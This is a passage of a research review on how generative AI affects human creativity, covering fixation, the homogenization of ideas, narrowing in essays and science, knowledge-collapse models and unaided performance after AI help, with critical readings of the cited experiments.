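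In their comments, 15 participants described losing confidence or becoming lazy because the AI was so capable and convenient, while 13 said it had helped them find, develop or broaden ideas. One participant who had started with AI said its ideas were so good that it was hard to think of anything more creative.

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) reports two larger experiments that ended with a round in which nobody had AI. In the first, 460 people took the alternative uses test, which asks for unusual uses of common objects like a shoe or a tyre. For the first three objects, some had no help, some saw seven ideas from GPT-4o, and some saw seven strategies for coming up with ideas. Everyone then played a video game for a minute and took the test without help on a new object.

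People who had seen ready-made ideas later produced unaided ideas about as original and varied as those of people who had worked without AI. If finished answers limit thinking, they should have done worst. Instead, the people who had seen strategies did worse on both measures. The result was similar in the second experiment, in which 640 people had to find a word that links three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". Those who had received hints from the AI later solved fewer puzzles alone than those who had worked without it, by 10.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6). Those who had received the AI's answers did not do significantly worse.

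It's unclear why guidance did more harm than answers. Kumar and colleagues point out that the guidance was longer and took more effort to read, so people may have been tired by the time they reached the last round. People given guidance may also have kept applying the same few strategies to every object.

These final rounds test the two-step account only loosely, because the objects and puzzles were new, and uses for a tyre don't obviously compete in memory with uses for a shoe. The earlier rounds test it more closely, since people saw the AI's ideas for the same object they were working on. Their submissions were no less original or varied than those of people without AI, which counts against a strong version of fixation. This evidence isn't decisive, because people could submit the AI's ideas, which may have made up for a narrower range of their own.

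*Decoupling of Usefulness and Novelty* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that AI made work look more novel in a realistic design task. The researchers asked 36 people with some graphic design experience to make social media advertisements for a research group. Each person worked for 25 minutes with ChatGPT and its image generator and for 25 minutes without AI, in random order. Five members of the research group and 155 online volunteers then rated the 105 eligible designs without knowing which were made with AI.

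On a seven-point scale, the research group's members rated the AI-supported designs 0.8 points higher for creativity and 1.3 points higher for unconventionality. The volunteers also rated them higher on both. Neither set of raters found them more useful as advertisements. Some designs drew complaints about clutter and illegible text. Fu and colleagues did not measure fixation, so these results don't settle whether AI reduced it. Raters judged unconventionality by how far they agreed that a design was "weird", and a picture can look weird while the idea behind it is ordinary.

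Participants also took the alternative uses test alone after each session. Overall, they did about equally well whether they had just used AI or not. The 12 people who had never used AI for design did better after the AI session, averaging 14.3 uses compared with 12.5 after the session without AI. AI may have stimulated them, but this result comes from a small subgroup in a study that made many comparisons.

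### Suggestions that widen the search

The strongest reply to the worry about fixation is that people also fixate without AI. *Need Something Different?* (George and Wiley, 2020) describes a default tendency to rely too heavily on familiar information in tasks such as the alternative uses test. Smith and colleagues cite research by Ward in which people who based their imaginary creatures on particular Earth animals invented less, although nobody had shown them an example. A chatbot's first suggestion may therefore replace a person's own first idea, which could have been just as limiting.

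Whether the replacement helps depends on what the person would otherwise have thought of. If the garden-centre employee would have repeated last year's campaign, a workshop for beginners may be new to her and lead to further ideas. In the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, the AI's suggestions scored almost half a point higher for originality on a five-point scale than the ideas of the people who saw them. Many people could therefore benefit from such a list.

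The employee stands to lose more from seeing an AI suggestion first if she would otherwise have started from something the model is unlikely to know. De Freitas and colleagues point to research on "lead users", people who invent their own solutions because existing products don't meet their unusual needs. What they know comes from practice, and much of it is never written down, so a model trained on text is unlikely to supply it. The employee's knowledge of the retired customers who come for the café is a modest example. She loses little if a chatbot's typical plan replaces a typical plan of her own, but more if she reads it before thinking about those customers.

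## Do people who use AI come up with more similar ideas?

Fixation limits the ideas of one person, while homogenization concerns the ideas of many people taken together.

Many experiments have found that people who use AI come up with ideas that are rated higher on average but are more similar to each other. As an invented example, suppose ten garden centres each ask a planner for one spring promotion. Without AI, the planners come up with nine different ideas, which customers rate 5 out of 10 on average. With AI, the average rises to 6, but there are only five different ideas, so a shopper who visits all ten centres sees less variety.

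How much the lost variety matters depends on what the ideas are for. Suppose one company collects all of them and uses only the best. If ratings follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the best of nine ideas will on average score about 1.49s above the mean, and the best of five about 1.16s above it. The group without AI then has the better top idea only if

5 + 1.49s > 6 + 1.16s

which requires s to be about 3 points or more, a very wide spread on a ten-point scale. So the company would usually still be better off with AI. That changes if AI also makes the ideas more even in quality. With a spread of 2 points without AI and half a point with it, the best idea would score about 8.0 without AI and 6.6 with it.

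### Measuring similarity

Counting different ideas works for one-line promotions, although someone has to decide when two ideas are the same. For longer texts, researchers usually compute semantic similarity, a score of how close two texts are in meaning. A program called an embedding model turns each text into a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers or more. Its developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The score for texts A and B is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

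similarity(A, B) = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

A · B means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the products, and |A| is the length of vector A. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), A · B is 12 + 12 = 24 and each vector has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. To score a whole group, researchers average over pairs of texts. Many report one minus the similarity, so that a higher number means more variety.

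This score reflects both people's ideas and how they word them. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) describes embeddings as capturing both meaning and style, so it uses a set of measures. If two planners describe different promotions in the same chatbot's phrases, their ideas may score as more alike than they are. Text length also affects the score. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) cites two papers in which longer texts scored as more similar to one another. If AI leads people to write more, their texts could therefore score as more similar even if their ideas don't converge.

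*AI and jobs* (2025), a review, describes a reanalysis of an experiment by Lee and Chung in which people invented toys. Only 6% of the ideas from the ChatGPT group were unique, compared with 100% of those from people working without it. The reanalysis used semantic similarity to judge which ideas were the same, and results for the other tasks were less extreme.

### The short-story experiment

Doshi and Hauser (2024) ran the best-known experiment on homogenization, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people in the UK to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults, set at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. They randomly assigned the writers to a group that had no AI, a group that could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, or a group that could request up to five. Writers could not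 paste the AI's text into their stories or change the prompt that produced it. Of those offered AI ideas, 88% asked for at least one.

Another 600 people then each read roughly six stories and rated them on nine-point scales, before learning whether the writers had used AI. The novelty rating combined how novel, original and rare a story seemed. "Usefulness" meant how well it suited its audience and how likely it was to become a published book. The table shows how stories by the two groups with AI differed from stories by unaided writers.

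| Measure | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---:|---:|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (100-point scale) | +0.9 points | +0.7 points |

The least creative writers gained most. Before writing, everyone had taken a short test in which they listed ten words as different as possible. Among low scorers, access to five AI ideas raised novelty by 10.7% and usefulness by 11.5%, and readers found their stories up to 26.6% better written. High scorers gained almost nothing, and with five ideas available the two groups received about the same ratings. Doshi and Hauser found no evidence that AI produced better stories than the most creative people could write alone. In the calculation above, losing variety does the most harm in this situation, because AI raises the average without raising the top.

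The increase in similarity was statistically clear but small. Unaided stories differed by up to 8.1 points in how closely they resembled the rest of their group, and access to AI raised similarity by about a tenth of that range. Length is unlikely to explain the increase, since every story had eight sentences. The AI's ideas are a more likely cause. Stories by people with access to AI were about 4 points closer to an AI idea than unaided stories were to AI ideas their writers had never seen.

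Everyday use could have a larger or smaller effect. Every writer with the same topic drew ideas from the same prompt, which probably made the ideas more alike than if people had written their own prompts. But the writers had to put everything into their own words, so people who paste in whole paragraphs from a chatbot may converge more.

Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma. A writer who learns that AI improves her ratings has a reason to use it again, and she suffers almost none of the harm if everyone's stories become more alike.

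### Combining the studies

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), the most complete synthesis so far, combines 61 results from 19 studies that compared people using generative AI with people working without it. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports a small but statistically significant average effect (d = 0.334). If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen score from the AI group would be higher than one from the comparison group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference. De Rooij and Biskjaer report that publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often than dull ones, does not explain the effect.

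An earlier synthesis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), found a much larger effect, with AI reducing variety by 0.86 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 1.33). This estimate came from only six experiments in four papers, too few to test for publication bias, and it fell to 0.66 without one outlying result. One of the four papers also appears to have compared people's stories with stories written entirely by language models, which should show a bigger gap than comparing people who write with and without AI help. The smaller, newer estimate is therefore a better guide to how AI help affects the variety of people's ideas.

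De Rooij and Biskjaer found that AI homogenized ideas more when people had to solve a defined problem than when they did open-ended exercises such as the alternative uses test. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, gives improving public transport as an example of a defined problem and suggests that people rely more on the AI's predictable suggestions when they need a specific solution. If so, the garden-centre employee's request for a spring sales plan is the kind of task most likely to produce similar ideas. The synthesis also contains tentative evidence that the effect persists after people stop using AI and occurs outside the laboratory.

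None of this shows that individuals become less creative. De Rooij and Biskjaer told Dolan that "our findings do not show that using AI reduces creativity". Holzner and colleagues found that people produced slightly more creative work with AI than without it, by 0.27 standard deviations (0.02 to 0.53). A larger synthesis of 44 studies, *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement*, found a gain of 0.54 (0.27 to 0.81), though it notes possible publication bias. Both figures measure gains in work done with AI, not changes in unaided performance.

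### Does it help to use a different chatbot?

Most experiments gave everyone the same model, so people's ideas might have converged only because they shared a source. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, tested this by giving three creativity tests to 22 language models and 102 people. They used seven models, each from a different developer, for the main comparison. The models scored about as well as the people on individual originality, slightly higher on two tests and slightly lower on the third. But the models' answers were much more like one another than the people's. The table shows the variety within each group, measured as one minus the cosine similarity.

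| Task | Seven models | People |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unusual uses for an object | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Unusual uses, one-word answers only | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| A chain of words, each suggested by the last | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.67 | 0.82 |

Wenger and Kenett included the one-word comparison to check that the models weren't just phrasing their answers alike. The gap remained but was half as large, so the form of the answers probably explains part of the original difference.

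Telling the models to be as bold and original as possible, and promising them $200 for the highest score, raised variety on the uses test only slightly, from 0.46 to 0.58, still well below the human figure. Increasing the randomness made the answers more varied, but they soon became gibberish (Dolan, 2026, *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*).

Switching to another company's model may therefore add little variety. In another comparison, responses from five versions of Meta's Llama were almost as varied as those from the seven models from different companies (0.441 and 0.445), a difference that was not statistically significant. The models date from 2024, but GPT-5.6 Sol's first ideas covered a narrow range in Deng, Brucks and Toubia's fitness-product study, which suggests that newer models are not clearly better.

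Other researchers have found the same resemblance in longer answers. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a study by Jiang, Chai and colleagues in which models from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba, reached 82% overlap. Some answers shared long passages word for word. The cause is unclear, but it may include overlapping training text, similar use of human ratings and training on text that other models wrote. In design tasks, *IDEAFix* found that models from different providers heavily favoured digital and technological solutions.

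These comparisons cover only what models produce by themselves. They show that people who use different chatbots may start from similar suggestions, but not how similar their finished work will be, because people can reject or rework what they read.

### Which part of the work people keep

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment on how people and AI should divide the work. Each story passed through a chain of six stages, with a new contributor at each. The first planned the story, the second wrote a draft, and the rest took turns reviewing and revising it, for two rounds. In some chains people did everything, in others GPT-4 Turbo did everything, and in the rest people took one role and the AI did the others. The researchers planned 24 chains for each arrangement, spread over four writing prompts. The 427 drafts and revisions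 involved 333 human contributors, and 227 other people rated them for creativity on a seven-point scale.

Stories written entirely by AI were rated more creative than those written entirely by people (5.1 against 4.4) but were far less varied (0.19 against 0.53, measured as one minus similarity). For example, two separate AI chains produced stories about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter.

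In the mixed chains, variety depended on which job people had:

| What people did | What AI did afterwards | Variety of the final stories |
|---|---|---:|
| Planned the story | Wrote, reviewed and revised it | 0.36 |
| Wrote the draft from an AI plan | Reviewed and revised it | 0.28 |
| Reviewed each version | Revised it | 0.21 |
| Revised each version | Nothing after the last revision | 0.40 |

When people commented on AI's drafts and left it to make the changes, the stories were no more varied than those AI wrote alone. Many people now work with AI this way. Human drafts were about as varied as drafts AI wrote from human plans, but they lost more of that variety as AI revised them. Distinctive plans seem to survive AI editing better than distinctive prose.

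Li and colleagues recommend that people do the planning, because they found that human revision added variety but lowered creativity. The evidence that it added variety is much stronger than the evidence that it lowered creativity. Among the chains that mixed people and AI, those in which people revised the stories had the lowest average creativity rating (4.5). But after correction for multiple comparisons, none of the mixed arrangements differed significantly in creativity from AI alone or from one another. Each arrangement had so few chains that the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

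Not all of the variety in the human stories was valuable, either. In one all-human chain, the draft ignored the prompt and described a young man sleeping on a bench. The next person turned the scene into an AI waking to its first conscious experience, and the creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75. When variety is measured by similarity scores, a story that misses the brief can add to it, just as a brilliantly original one can.

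The writers and raters were amateurs, and the AI was an older model on a setting that limited its randomness. Raising the randomness made the AI stories more varied, but still less varied than human ones. Who supplied the idea also mattered in an experiment in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), where people wrote metaphors with AI help at different points. The range shrank when AI supplied the ideas, but not when people supplied them and AI polished the wording.

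### When AI doesn't narrow the range

*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that as a growing share of a population worked with one AI agent, individual work improved and took less effort, but variety across the population declined. More varied agents and closer back-and-forth between person and AI helped preserve that variety. This is consistent with Wenger and Kenett's results, because a designer can make agents differ on purpose, whereas popular chatbots resemble one another by default.

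In one experiment, people's ideas became more varied when AI took part. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) had people play a guessing game in groups made up of humans, agents running Google's Gemini 2.5, or both. People made significantly more unique guesses when AI players were present, and performed slightly better. The AI players also used a wider range of words when they played with humans. People's guesses may not have converged because the AI was another member of the group and they still had to make their own guesses, but the experiment did not test what happens when AI drafts the guesses for them.

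## Is the range of ideas narrowing outside the laboratory?

Outside experiments, researchers don't control who uses AI, and people often use it without telling anyone, so researchers have to look for changes in large collections of writing. Several collections show some narrowing since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It is harder to tell how much of this AI caused and whether the narrowing will grow.

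### College applicants' essays

*The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, by Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, is the largest study of this kind. It compared personal statements, the essays in which college applicants describe themselves, from before and after ChatGPT's release, using essays by 372,793 applicants to four US universities. As the researchers had predicted, the words in each essay became more varied after the release, while the ideas its sentences expressed became less varied and whole essays became more similar in meaning.

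Applicants' essays can differ in wording but draw the same lesson. For example, one applicant may write that an injury "tempered" them, another that it "honed" their character, and a third that it "forged" their resilience.

Readers don't seem to mark the essays down for being alike. People and AI raters both judged the later essays more creative, even when they considered many essays together, and the wider vocabulary statistically explained the higher ratings. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) found that vocabulary has also widened in Korean journal abstracts. The average abstract used a steady 87 or so different words from 2018 to 2023, then 98 by 2026, though abstracts were hardly any longer.

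A before-and-after comparison can show that essays changed, and roughly when, but not why, because other things changed too. *Impersonal Statements*, an earlier version of the study, reports that neither existing trends nor the pandemic explained the shift. Such checks are less able to rule out a cause that arose at about the same time as ChatGPT's release. In June 2023, seven months after the release, the US Supreme Court barred colleges from considering race in admissions but left applicants free to write about how race had affected their lives, and some colleges rewrote their essay questions. These changes could have led many applicants to similar themes even without AI. *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, another earlier version, reports that the shifts were largest among racial and linguistic minorities, which these changes might also help explain.

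Moon and colleagues therefore also ran three controlled experiments. According to the Greek newspaper To Vima, students uploaded essays they had written before 2022 and used AI either to revise them or to write new ones. Both uses made the words more varied but the ideas less varied, though revised essays stayed more distinct than those AI wrote from scratch. Neither a court ruling nor a new set of applicants can explain that result. Together with the timing of the change in real applications, it is good evidence that AI caused at least part of the narrowing.

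The comparison can't show how strongly AI affected its users, because it averages them with non-users. If a quarter of applicants used AI and nobody else's writing changed, the average shift would be only a quarter of the shift among users. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) gives some idea of how common such use has become. It used commercial AI detectors, which can make mistakes, to analyse nearly 7,500 applications to a US master's programme in public policy. In the latest admissions cycle, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that AI had probably mostly written. Essays improved in quality after ChatGPT's release, but applicants with AI-written essays were less likely to get in than similar applicants without them.

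A comparison group makes this kind of study more convincing. The petition site Change.org introduced an AI writing tool in some countries before others, so researchers could subtract the change in countries without the tool from the change in countries with it, which removes any shared trend. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) found that access to the tool made petitions more alike but raised the variety of their vocabulary by 6%, much the same combination as in the college essays. The petitions did no better, and on some measures did worse.

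The overall effect outside the laboratory looks modest so far. Dolan reports that De Rooij and Biskjaer tentatively estimated a small loss of variety in real-world comparisons.

### Scientific papers

Scientists who use AI also appear to cluster around fewer topics, but the best-known evidence mostly concerns tools older than chatbots. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* later accepted, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) analysed 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, chemistry, geology, materials science, medicine and physics. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI, based on their titles and abstracts, and it found 310,957, or 0.75% of the total.

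To measure breadth, they turned each paper into a vector and compared random batches of 1,000 AI papers with equally large batches of other papers. A batch's "knowledge extent" is the distance from its average position, c, to the paper furthest from it:

knowledge extent = max |pᵢ − c|

Here pᵢ is the vector for paper i. Across 1,000 repetitions, the median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. One unusual paper can determine the extent of a batch, but AI papers were also more concentrated on a second measure, based on how evenly papers spread across topics.

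Hao and colleagues write that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied by 4.63%". The figure compares papers that use AI with papers that don't. It doesn't mean that science as a whole covers 4.63% fewer topics than it would without AI. Papers that use AI make up less than 1% of the total and could hardly have had such an effect. Papers that share any one method, such as X-ray crystallography, would probably also cover fewer topics than a random sample of papers that don't.

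The most likely explanation for the gap is that AI suits fields with plenty of data. Hao and colleagues found that data availability greatly influenced where scientists adopted AI, while a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority were almost unrelated to adoption. Scientists may therefore be choosing questions their tools can handle, rather than all getting the same question from a chatbot. This could still narrow science over time, because the personal rewards are large. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. These are associations, and more productive scientists may have been quicker to adopt AI.

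The study provides little evidence about people who act on AI-written answers, because the AI methods it covers include decades-old statistical techniques and programs that classify images. Its results for the period since 2023 are consistent with the earlier ones, but Hao and colleagues call the newer results preliminary.

### Writers who moved away from AI's style

Averages can hide opposite responses to AI. In *Writing in Symbiosis*, a 2025 NeurIPS conference paper, Vivan Doshi (not the Doshi of the short-story experiment) and Li followed 2,100 people who posted on the chat platform Discord both before and after ChatGPT's release. They scored how AI-like a text was by comparing how well two language models could predict it, an older type of model trained only on text from before 2022 and a more recent one. Text counted as AI-like if the newer model predicted it much better.

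A computer program then grouped the writers by how their style had changed. It put 18% in a group whose writing had become more AI-like and 21% in a group that had kept or strengthened its earlier style. Another 41% had changed their style moderately while writing more about AI. The remaining fifth did not fit any group.

The average AI-likeness score also changed direction. By mid-2023, it had risen by 23% on Discord and by 15% in a separate collection of computer science papers. It later fell from those peaks by 18% and 12%, which would return both almost to their starting levels (1.23 × 0.82 is about 1.01). Doshi and Li suggest that writers began avoiding a style that readers had come to associate with AI. Alternatively, people may have switched to newer chatbots whose style the scoring models didn't detect as well.

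This is evidence against the idea that everyone's prose is steadily converging. It doesn't contradict the essay study, because Doshi and Li measured style, and people can avoid the phrases a chatbot uses most while keeping its ideas. Also, few people need a draft for a casual chat message. The only change in subject matter that Doshi and Li report is that people in both collections wrote more about AI. That is a convergence, but any big news story would have the same effect.

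### How narrowing could feed on itself

A small loss of variety would matter more if it led to further losses. *RAG Collapse* (2026) describes one way this could happen. A writer working on an article about the best film of all time asks ChatGPT for a list, then writes the article herself. Other chatbots later use the article as a source. No AI detector would flag it, because a person wrote every word, but the films came from a model's list. Writers who all relied on Google's top results could start the same loop, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

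Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, simulated a loop of this kind. "Knowledge collapse" is his term for a progressive narrowing of the information available to people, and of what they think is worth looking for. The simulation works as follows:

1. A bell-shaped curve represents everything there is to know, with common knowledge in the middle and rare or eccentric knowledge in the tails.
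2. In each round, 25 people choose whether to learn in the traditional way, to use a cheaper AI or not to learn at all. Traditional learning draws a point from anywhere on the curve. The AI draws only from the middle, within 0.75 standard deviations of the average.
3. The 100 most recent points make up public knowledge. People earn more if their point brings public knowledge closer to the truth, and they gradually learn which method pays better. If everyone neglects the tails, exploring them becomes more rewarding.
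4. Every ten rounds a new generation takes over. It assumes that public knowledge is all there is, so it draws from a narrower curve.

Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the gap was 0.09 when AI cost the same as traditional learning, 0.22 when AI was 20% cheaper and 0.40 when it was half the price. (He describes the last gap as 3.2 times the first, but 0.40 is more than four times 0.09.)

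The result depends on how much the AI leaves out and on whether people forget that anything is missing. On an ordinary bell curve, a cut-off of 0.75 standard deviations removes about 45% of all knowledge. If everyone used such an AI, the spread of knowledge would shrink to about 42% of its original width in one generation and 17% in two. With a cut-off of two standard deviations, which removes only about 5%, the spread would still be 88% of its original width after one generation and 77% after two. Peterson likewise found little effect with the wider cut-off. When he removed the change of generations, the tails became thinner but the loss didn't grow over time. Collapse was also milder when people learned faster which method was more worthwhile.

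Libraries and archives should slow the feedback loop that narrows ideas, since a new generation can read what an older one wrote. Peterson replies that knowledge is effectively lost if nobody thinks it is worth looking up.

### What if people stop learning?

In Peterson's simulation, people learn from a source that is too narrow. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, ask what happens if good AI advice leads people to learn less. They divide knowledge into general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of one's own situation, such as a particular patient's symptoms. People who work to learn gain some of both. They benefit from understanding their own situation, while the general knowledge they produce mostly helps others. Accurate personal advice from an AI removes much of their reason to do that work, so they produce less general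 knowledge.

General knowledge also goes out of date. Acemoglu and colleagues measure the stock of it, X, by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of people's best estimate. From one period to the next,

1 / X(next) = 1 / (X + new learning) + drift

where drift is how much the world changes. Suppose the drift is 0.1, the stock is 5 and people add 5 through learning. Then 1/10 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the next stock is again 5. If new learning halves to 2.5 and stays there, the stock falls to 4.3, then 4.0, and settles at about 3.9. Halving the effort has cost about a fifth of the knowledge, and nothing has collapsed.

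A collapse can happen only if people keep reducing their effort as knowledge falls. They do so in the model because learning about their own situation is less useful when they lack the general knowledge to interpret it. Collapse becomes possible when the elasticity of effort exceeds 4, meaning that people cut their effort by more than 4% when its reward falls by 1%.

That number comes from comparing the effort people make with the effort needed to keep knowledge steady. When a very small stock of knowledge shrinks to a quarter of its size, the reward for effort roughly halves. The effort needed to maintain the stock falls to a sixteenth, because there is less knowledge to go out of date. The table shows how people respond at three elasticities.

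| Elasticity of effort | Effort people make, compared with before | Effort needed, compared with before | Result |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/16 | Knowledge recovers |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1/16 | Borderline |
| 6 | 1/64 | 1/16 | Knowledge keeps shrinking |

Above an elasticity of 4, a society that starts with too little general knowledge loses all of it, and every society does once AI advice passes a certain level of accuracy. Below 4, general knowledge survives, but more accurate advice still reduces it. In both cases people are best off with AI of intermediate accuracy, so Acemoglu and colleagues consider making its advice deliberately less precise. They also find that better ways of sharing what people learn always help. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) considers deliberate imprecision politically and commercially unrealistic in most cases, but supports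 investing in institutions that collect and check human knowledge.

Nobody knows whether the elasticity is close to 4, and *Cognitive Commons* points out that Acemoglu and colleagues don't measure it. An elasticity of 4 means that a 10% fall in the reward for learning cuts effort by about a third, which seems a lot for a profession with compulsory training. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves say that minimum standards, as in medicine, make effort less elastic. An elasticity that high might be more plausible for voluntary work. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research that found less activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, as people turned to AI instead. But fewer posts needn't mean less knowledge if people had already answered the missing questions many times.

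Another critic, Robbins, argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model leaves out overlapping generations and differences in what people want, and that including an older generation would change its results about stability. People can also notice when AI fails them. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues in which people could copy an AI or learn for themselves. Easy copying brought the population no lasting benefit until people could relearn something after a copied answer failed. Relearning helps only with failures that people can detect, and the essay raters' judgements suggest that a lack of variety is hard to see.

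### Can AI supply the new ideas?

The main version of the model by Acemoglu and colleagues assumes that AI advises people on their own situations and adds nothing to general knowledge. This isn't true of AI in general. Hao and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a program that learned from known protein structures to predict unknown ones accurately. Anyone can look up its predictions and build on them, so they are general knowledge in the model's sense.

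Today's chatbots also seem to be the opposite of what the assumption describes. The garden-centre employee's chatbot had information about garden retail but not about her own customers. Acemoglu and colleagues have in mind future agents with detailed information about each user's circumstances, and their argument applies better to those.

They do consider an AI that generates new knowledge. As long as it can't fully replace human learning, more accurate advice still discourages effort and a collapse can still occur, but some general knowledge survives. How much survives depends on how much AI can discover without people, which probably varies by field. A computer can check a mathematical proof, so researchers can discard failures with confidence, but much other research has no such test. The supply of data also matters. Hao and colleagues expect AI-based research to neglect questions with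 little data, such as those about the origins of natural phenomena.

Even an AI that often had new ideas could make people's ideas more alike. Suppose a chatbot invents a good spring campaign that no garden centre has tried, recommends it to all of them, and they all run it. Mathematicians lose nothing by all accepting the same correct proof, but sameness matters more for campaigns and personal statements, whose value depends partly on being different, and for research, where nobody knows in advance which approach will work.

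The number of separate sources may therefore matter as much as how inventive each one is. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models AI systems that learn from people's beliefs and feed a summary back to them. In the model, systems trained on local or specialised information improved what people learned in every setting considered. Replacing those systems with a single global one made people worse informed about at least one subject.

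## How well do people perform when the AI is taken away?

In several randomised experiments, people who had practised with a chatbot scored between 5 and 17 percentage points lower on unaided tests than people who had never had one, though the largest gap is unreliable.

A gap like this can have several causes. The AI users may have lost an ability. They may have improved less than the others because they missed practice, as in the invented example of the trainee planners. Or they may be able to do the task but not feel like trying. A comparison group can reveal missed practice, but only a fall in the same people's scores on equally hard problems suggests that they lost an ability. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to use AI, because they can still do missed practice later, but losing an ability would leave them worse off than before they started.

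In *Is AI making us stupid?*, a theoretical review, Cash and colleagues separate learned skills, such as algebra, from basic capacities, such as working memory. Skills fade without practice. In *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?*, Dolan (2026) reports that the reviewers expect basic capacities to survive when people hand mental work to AI, because these capacities barely respond to training. The experiments below tested particular skills and knowledge, so they can't show that AI makes people less intelligent.

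### Three unaided problems

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems in about 13 minutes, starting with ones as simple as 5/6 − 1/3 and moving on to ones that took two or three steps. For the first 12 problems, just over half of the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar and were encouraged to use it. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer by typing "answer?". Then the sidebar disappeared, and everyone did the last three problems alone. The researchers had told participants that the AI would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones.

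Participants could skip a problem. They received the same pay however many they solved, and saw the correct solution after a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence, because someone who had tried and failed could guess instead without penalty.

The second experiment repeated the first with 667 people and a better design. In the third, 201 people answered multiple-choice reading comprehension questions about pairs of short texts, five with or without AI and then three alone. The table shows how people did on the last three problems.

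| Experiment | Solved: AI group | Solved: comparison group | Cohen's d (95% interval) | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: comparison group | Cohen's d (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fractions, first | 57% | 74% | −0.45 (−0.69 to −0.22) | 20% | 11% | 0.27 (0.04 to 0.51) |
| Fractions, second | 71% | 77% | −0.20 (−0.36 to −0.03) | 10% | 7% | 0.10 (−0.07 to 0.26) |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | −0.42 (−0.73 to −0.11) | 8% | 1% | 0.42 (0.11 to 0.72) |

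The 17-point gap in the first experiment is unreliable because Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. Almost anyone with GPT-5 could solve three problems by asking for the answers. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone but only 6 of the 191 who had AI, which left more weak performers in the AI group. This could explain most of the gap. If the excluded people solved 10% of the last three problems, including them would shrink the gap from 17 points to about 2.

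Liu and colleagues recognised this flaw and fixed it in the second experiment. Everyone first took three easy problems without AI. The researchers excluded anyone who got all three wrong or failed the attention check, which removed about 12% of one group and 13% of the other. People working alone also had a sidebar of solutions they had already seen, which disappeared when the AI did. The gap fell to 6 points, or about one fewer correct answer for every five or six people. Among people who had got all three easy problems right, the gap was 7 points.

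Skipping rates differed by only 3 points in this experiment, which could be due to chance. Skipped problems counted as wrong. On the problems people attempted, the AI group got about 79% right and the others about 83%.

Even the second experiment treated the groups slightly differently. Its instructions urged people working alone to use pen and paper and take their time, but gave the AI group no such advice. Someone who reaches the last three problems with their earlier working in front of them has an advantage that has little to do with skill. In the reading experiment, too, only the comparison group was told to take their time.

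Missed practice is a likely explanation for the rest of the gap in fractions. Ten minutes with a chatbot seems unlikely to make an adult forget how to add fractions, but it could make them miss useful practice. One of the last three problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was an exact repeat of an earlier one, and another contained the same sum. People working alone had already found that 2/3 + 1/4 is 11/12, or had seen the correct solution after getting the problem wrong. A person who typed "answer?" could have copied 11/20 without doing the addition.

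Five reading questions probably give less useful practice than 11 or 12 fraction problems, so reduced effort may explain more of the gap in reading than in fractions. The extra skips could account for about half of the reading gap. Liu and colleagues also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts in that time.

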